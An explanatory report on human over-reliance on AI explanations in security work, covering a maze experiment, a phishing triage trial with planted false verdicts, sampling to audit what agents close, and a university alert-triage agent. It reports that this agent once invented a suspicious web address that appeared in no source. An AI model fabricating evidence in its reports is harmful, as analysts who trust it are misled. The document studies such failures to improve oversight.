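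*Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) evaluated explanations for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. It found problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations. How useful people found each type of explanation also depended on whether they wanted to predict the agent's behaviour or understand it. The operator might learn to predict that exposed machines come first without knowing whether the formula or the two-group rule puts them there.

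### When checking is easier than doing the work

Automation bias is avoidable. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

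They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested route drawn on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the route. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Explanations helped more when they took less effort to check, and written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check than a drawn route. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

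A maze is an unusually favourable case because the route contains everything needed to check it. An explanation of an alert usually leaves out some of what is needed to check it. The note "B: not reachable from the internet" is easy to check if it links to the empty result of the inventory lookup. Without the link, the operator has to repeat the lookup, and at the end of a shift she may well trust the note instead.

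### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most direct evidence from security work concerns phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of the Microsoft agent described earlier, which sorts emails that employees have flagged as suspicious. Microsoft ran the trial and sells the agent.

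The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, whom Bono assigned at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and knew nothing about an agent.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and explanations.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group, but without any mention of an agent.

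Each analyst judged 25 emails from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Eleven of the 93 were malicious. The agent had classified them all correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing the verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible justification. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious".

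Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time, which matched its accuracy on the emails in the queue. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

The headline result is a calculation that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. It assumes that analysts look only at the emails the agent flags, though all three groups in fact judged every email. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If malicious emails are more common (20%) and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the factor falls to 3.1.

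Bono compares the aware and blind groups and attributes about 83% of the gain (78% to 87%, depending on the assumptions) to the agent's filtering of the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. Most of the gain therefore came from not having to look at harmless emails, which the agent can filter out without explaining anything.

The reversed verdicts show how the agent affected individual judgements:

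| Email | Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Recognised it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | Recognised it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (false) | Missed it | 46% | 17% |

Only the second and fourth differences are statistically significant. When the agent correctly cleared an email, its verdict helped analysts, but when it wrongly cleared one, they missed the attack almost three times as often. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 misses among 56 analysts and 9 among 52.

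An analyst with the agent would correctly judge about four more of the 19 emails that the agent correctly cleared, but would miss 0.3 more attacks per queue. Overall accuracy improves while error detection gets worse, as with the animal articles. The aware group also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, which Bono takes as evidence that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

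The trial can't show whether the explanations caused the extra misses, because the same group had access to both the verdicts and the explanations. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the explanation was in a separate text file, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the aware group always saw the falsely cleared email after the flagged ones. The blind group's results would have helped measure that effect, but Bono leaves them out of the comparison of errors.

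Some of the explanations may also have been easier to check than others. In explaining why one email was malicious, the agent cited a suspicious link in a fake DocuSign notification, which an analyst can find in the email. For a harmless email, it wrote that the investigation found "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". To check that, the analyst has to repeat the search that the agent was supposed to save them.

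### Should anyone review what the agent clears?

Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears. Analysts agree with the agent most of the time, so their review takes time and adds little protection. Microsoft's product already omits this review.

The same figures also support the opposite conclusion, that human review helps even when analysts are shown a false verdict. They caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails with the false verdict and 83% without it, but with no human review, none would have been caught.

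Bono's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 120 emails, 96 of them correctly, and clears 880, including 24 attacks. A harmless email took analysts about 1.8 minutes with the agent and 2.4 without it. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match the total for 25 emails only as minutes.)

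| Who reviews the 880 cleared emails | Time | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 hours | 0 | 24 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 26 hours | 13 | 11 |
| Analysts who don't see it | 35 hours | 20 | 4 |

Either kind of review takes about two hours for each attack caught. A company might reasonably decide that this is too long to spend on phishing emails that other defences may stop, or that it is worth it to avoid a break-in. The real time is probably longer, because the estimate assumes that analysts would stay as alert when only one email in 37 is malicious.

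If nobody reviews cleared emails, the company also can no longer measure recall, so it can't know whether Microsoft's 80% figure holds for its own email. Microsoft based that figure on large random samples, and somebody had to find out which of the cleared emails in them were malicious.

Security staff seem to worry about relying too much on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres and have used these models. Of the five risks they were shown, participants gave over-reliance the highest ratings, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Most wanted the models to err on the side of false alarms. One manager described how reviews might disappear without anyone deciding to stop them, as people skip one because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the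 model makes the decisions.

Many interviewees wanted the model's reasoning and sources so they could check its output. One objected that language models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong, so an explanation might increase trust in a mistake. The interviews record opinions, not error rates, but the phishing trial and the experiment with animal articles suggest that the objection is serious.

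### How many closed alerts to check

A team can compromise by checking a random sample of what the agent closes. The size of the sample depends on the share of closed alerts that are really attacks, $p$. (This is not the share of attacks that the agent misses. In the phishing example, the agent misses 20% of attacks, but only 2.7% of the cleared emails are attacks.) The chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one attack is

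$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ must be at least $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$, or roughly $3/p$. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every attack. If the reviewer recognises only a share $s$ of them, then $p \times s$ replaces $p$. The last two columns below use the recognition rates from the phishing trial.

| Closed alerts that are attacks | Perfect reviewer | Verdict hidden (83%) | Verdict shown (54%) |
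|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 70 | 110 |
| 1% | 300 | 360 | 550 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,600 | 5,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 36,000 | 55,000 |

If the trial's figures apply, hiding the agent's verdict from the reviewer reduces the necessary sample by about a third. This has few drawbacks for the team apart from the extra time analysts need without a verdict.

Checking ten closed alerts a day, at ten minutes each, takes an hour and 40 minutes and gives the team a sample of 300 in a month. If the sample contains no attacks and the reviewer is reliable, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of closed alerts are attacks. But for an agent that closes 3,500 alerts a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean more than 1,000 closed attacks that month.

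Random sampling hardly works for very rare attacks. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer would have to check more than half of the closed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the four wrongly closed attacks.

Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely helps the team find them. Among the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues' agents closed without finding any record, a sample of 15 would have had a 95% chance of including an attack. The team still needs some purely random checks, because the agent may make kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of.

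A team could also slip known attacks into the sample, much as Bono did with his reversed verdicts, to measure how many its reviewers catch. Regular checks would also keep analysts in practice.

### An agent in a university security centre

The phishing trial lasted less than an hour for each analyst. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when analysts used an agent in their daily work. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security operations centre for about 14 months and built an agent, the Companion, based on that work. The Companion searches the centre's logs and other sources and drafts a report on each alert, but it can't close an alert or change anything on the network.

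Other analysts could use the Companion during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 alerts. Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

| What the analyst kept | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommended action | 69% |

The analysts used the Companion's research much more readily than its judgement. In 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended, often while keeping nearly everything else. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which flags a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students at the university often set up such connections, but no source the Companion could search contained this information.

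The Companion and the analyst reached opposite verdicts in seven cases, and in all seven the Companion classified the alert as malicious while the analyst closed it as harmless. The Companion was clearly wrong in one case, where it treated a reference to malware in the alert's documentation as evidence that the malware was on the machine. The other six were judgement calls, most of which depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a rule had flagged its traffic as malicious.

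The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts. After the phishing trial, that unanimous agreement is not very reassuring. The Companion may have been right every time, but Banstola and colleagues didn't measure whether the final verdicts were correct.

### Evidence in a familiar format

Analysts barely used the Companion at first. It reported its search results accurately but only as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. When analysts write their own reports, they attach screenshots of the pages they consulted. The researchers therefore had the software capture a screenshot of each page and attach it to the draft.

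Analysts used the Companion for 1.4% of the centre's alerts in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. After the change, they kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of their reports. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because other things changed over the same period, including the layout of the drafts, and analysts had time to get used to the tool.

A screenshot is easy to check because analysts already know what the page should look like. It is also more reliable than a sentence written by the language model, because ordinary software captured it and the model could produce only text. In one case the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. It looked like every other address in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

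Like any other record, though, screenshots can't show which searches the agent should have made.

The Companion probably saved time, though the evidence is weak. Of its three main users, one closed alerts in a median of 9.9 minutes, against their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and another in 7.6 minutes, against an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, against an estimate of 8 minutes for routine alerts and 20 to 30 for complex ones. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the Companion and may have avoided the difficult ones.

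People other than security staff also prefer evidence. In a fact-checking experiment by Sun, participants cared most about the evidence behind the AI's answer, whether or not they also received an explanation. When the evidence appeared beside the answer, they consulted sources far more than people usually do when a system only provides links.

### Different readers, different explanations

Analysts in different jobs want different amounts of detail. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. Many centres divide their analysts into three tiers, and the interviews suggest a format for each:

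| Tier | Main job | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting new alerts | A short summary, the suspicious details and what to do next |
| 2 | Investigating escalated alerts | An account of how several alerts fit together |
| 3 | Searching for hidden attackers | How the model works, how uncertain it is and how it behaves over time |

Interviewees rarely mentioned sorting alerts with detailed charts of how much each input contributed. They cared more about context, such as whether an address had appeared in an earlier attack or how important the affected machine was. Rastogi and colleagues recommend showing a short explanation first and letting the analyst open further layers. That suits the operator, who has little time, as long as "no record found" isn't in a layer she never opens.

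The researchers also draw an illustrative curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They rated interviewees' statements for trust and complexity and averaged the ratings, so the curve doesn't show how much detail helps people make correct decisions.

They found that participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence, so asking analysts which format they like may be a poor way to choose one. A security team could instead test each format by including a few deliberately false dismissals, as Bono did, and counting how many the analysts catch.
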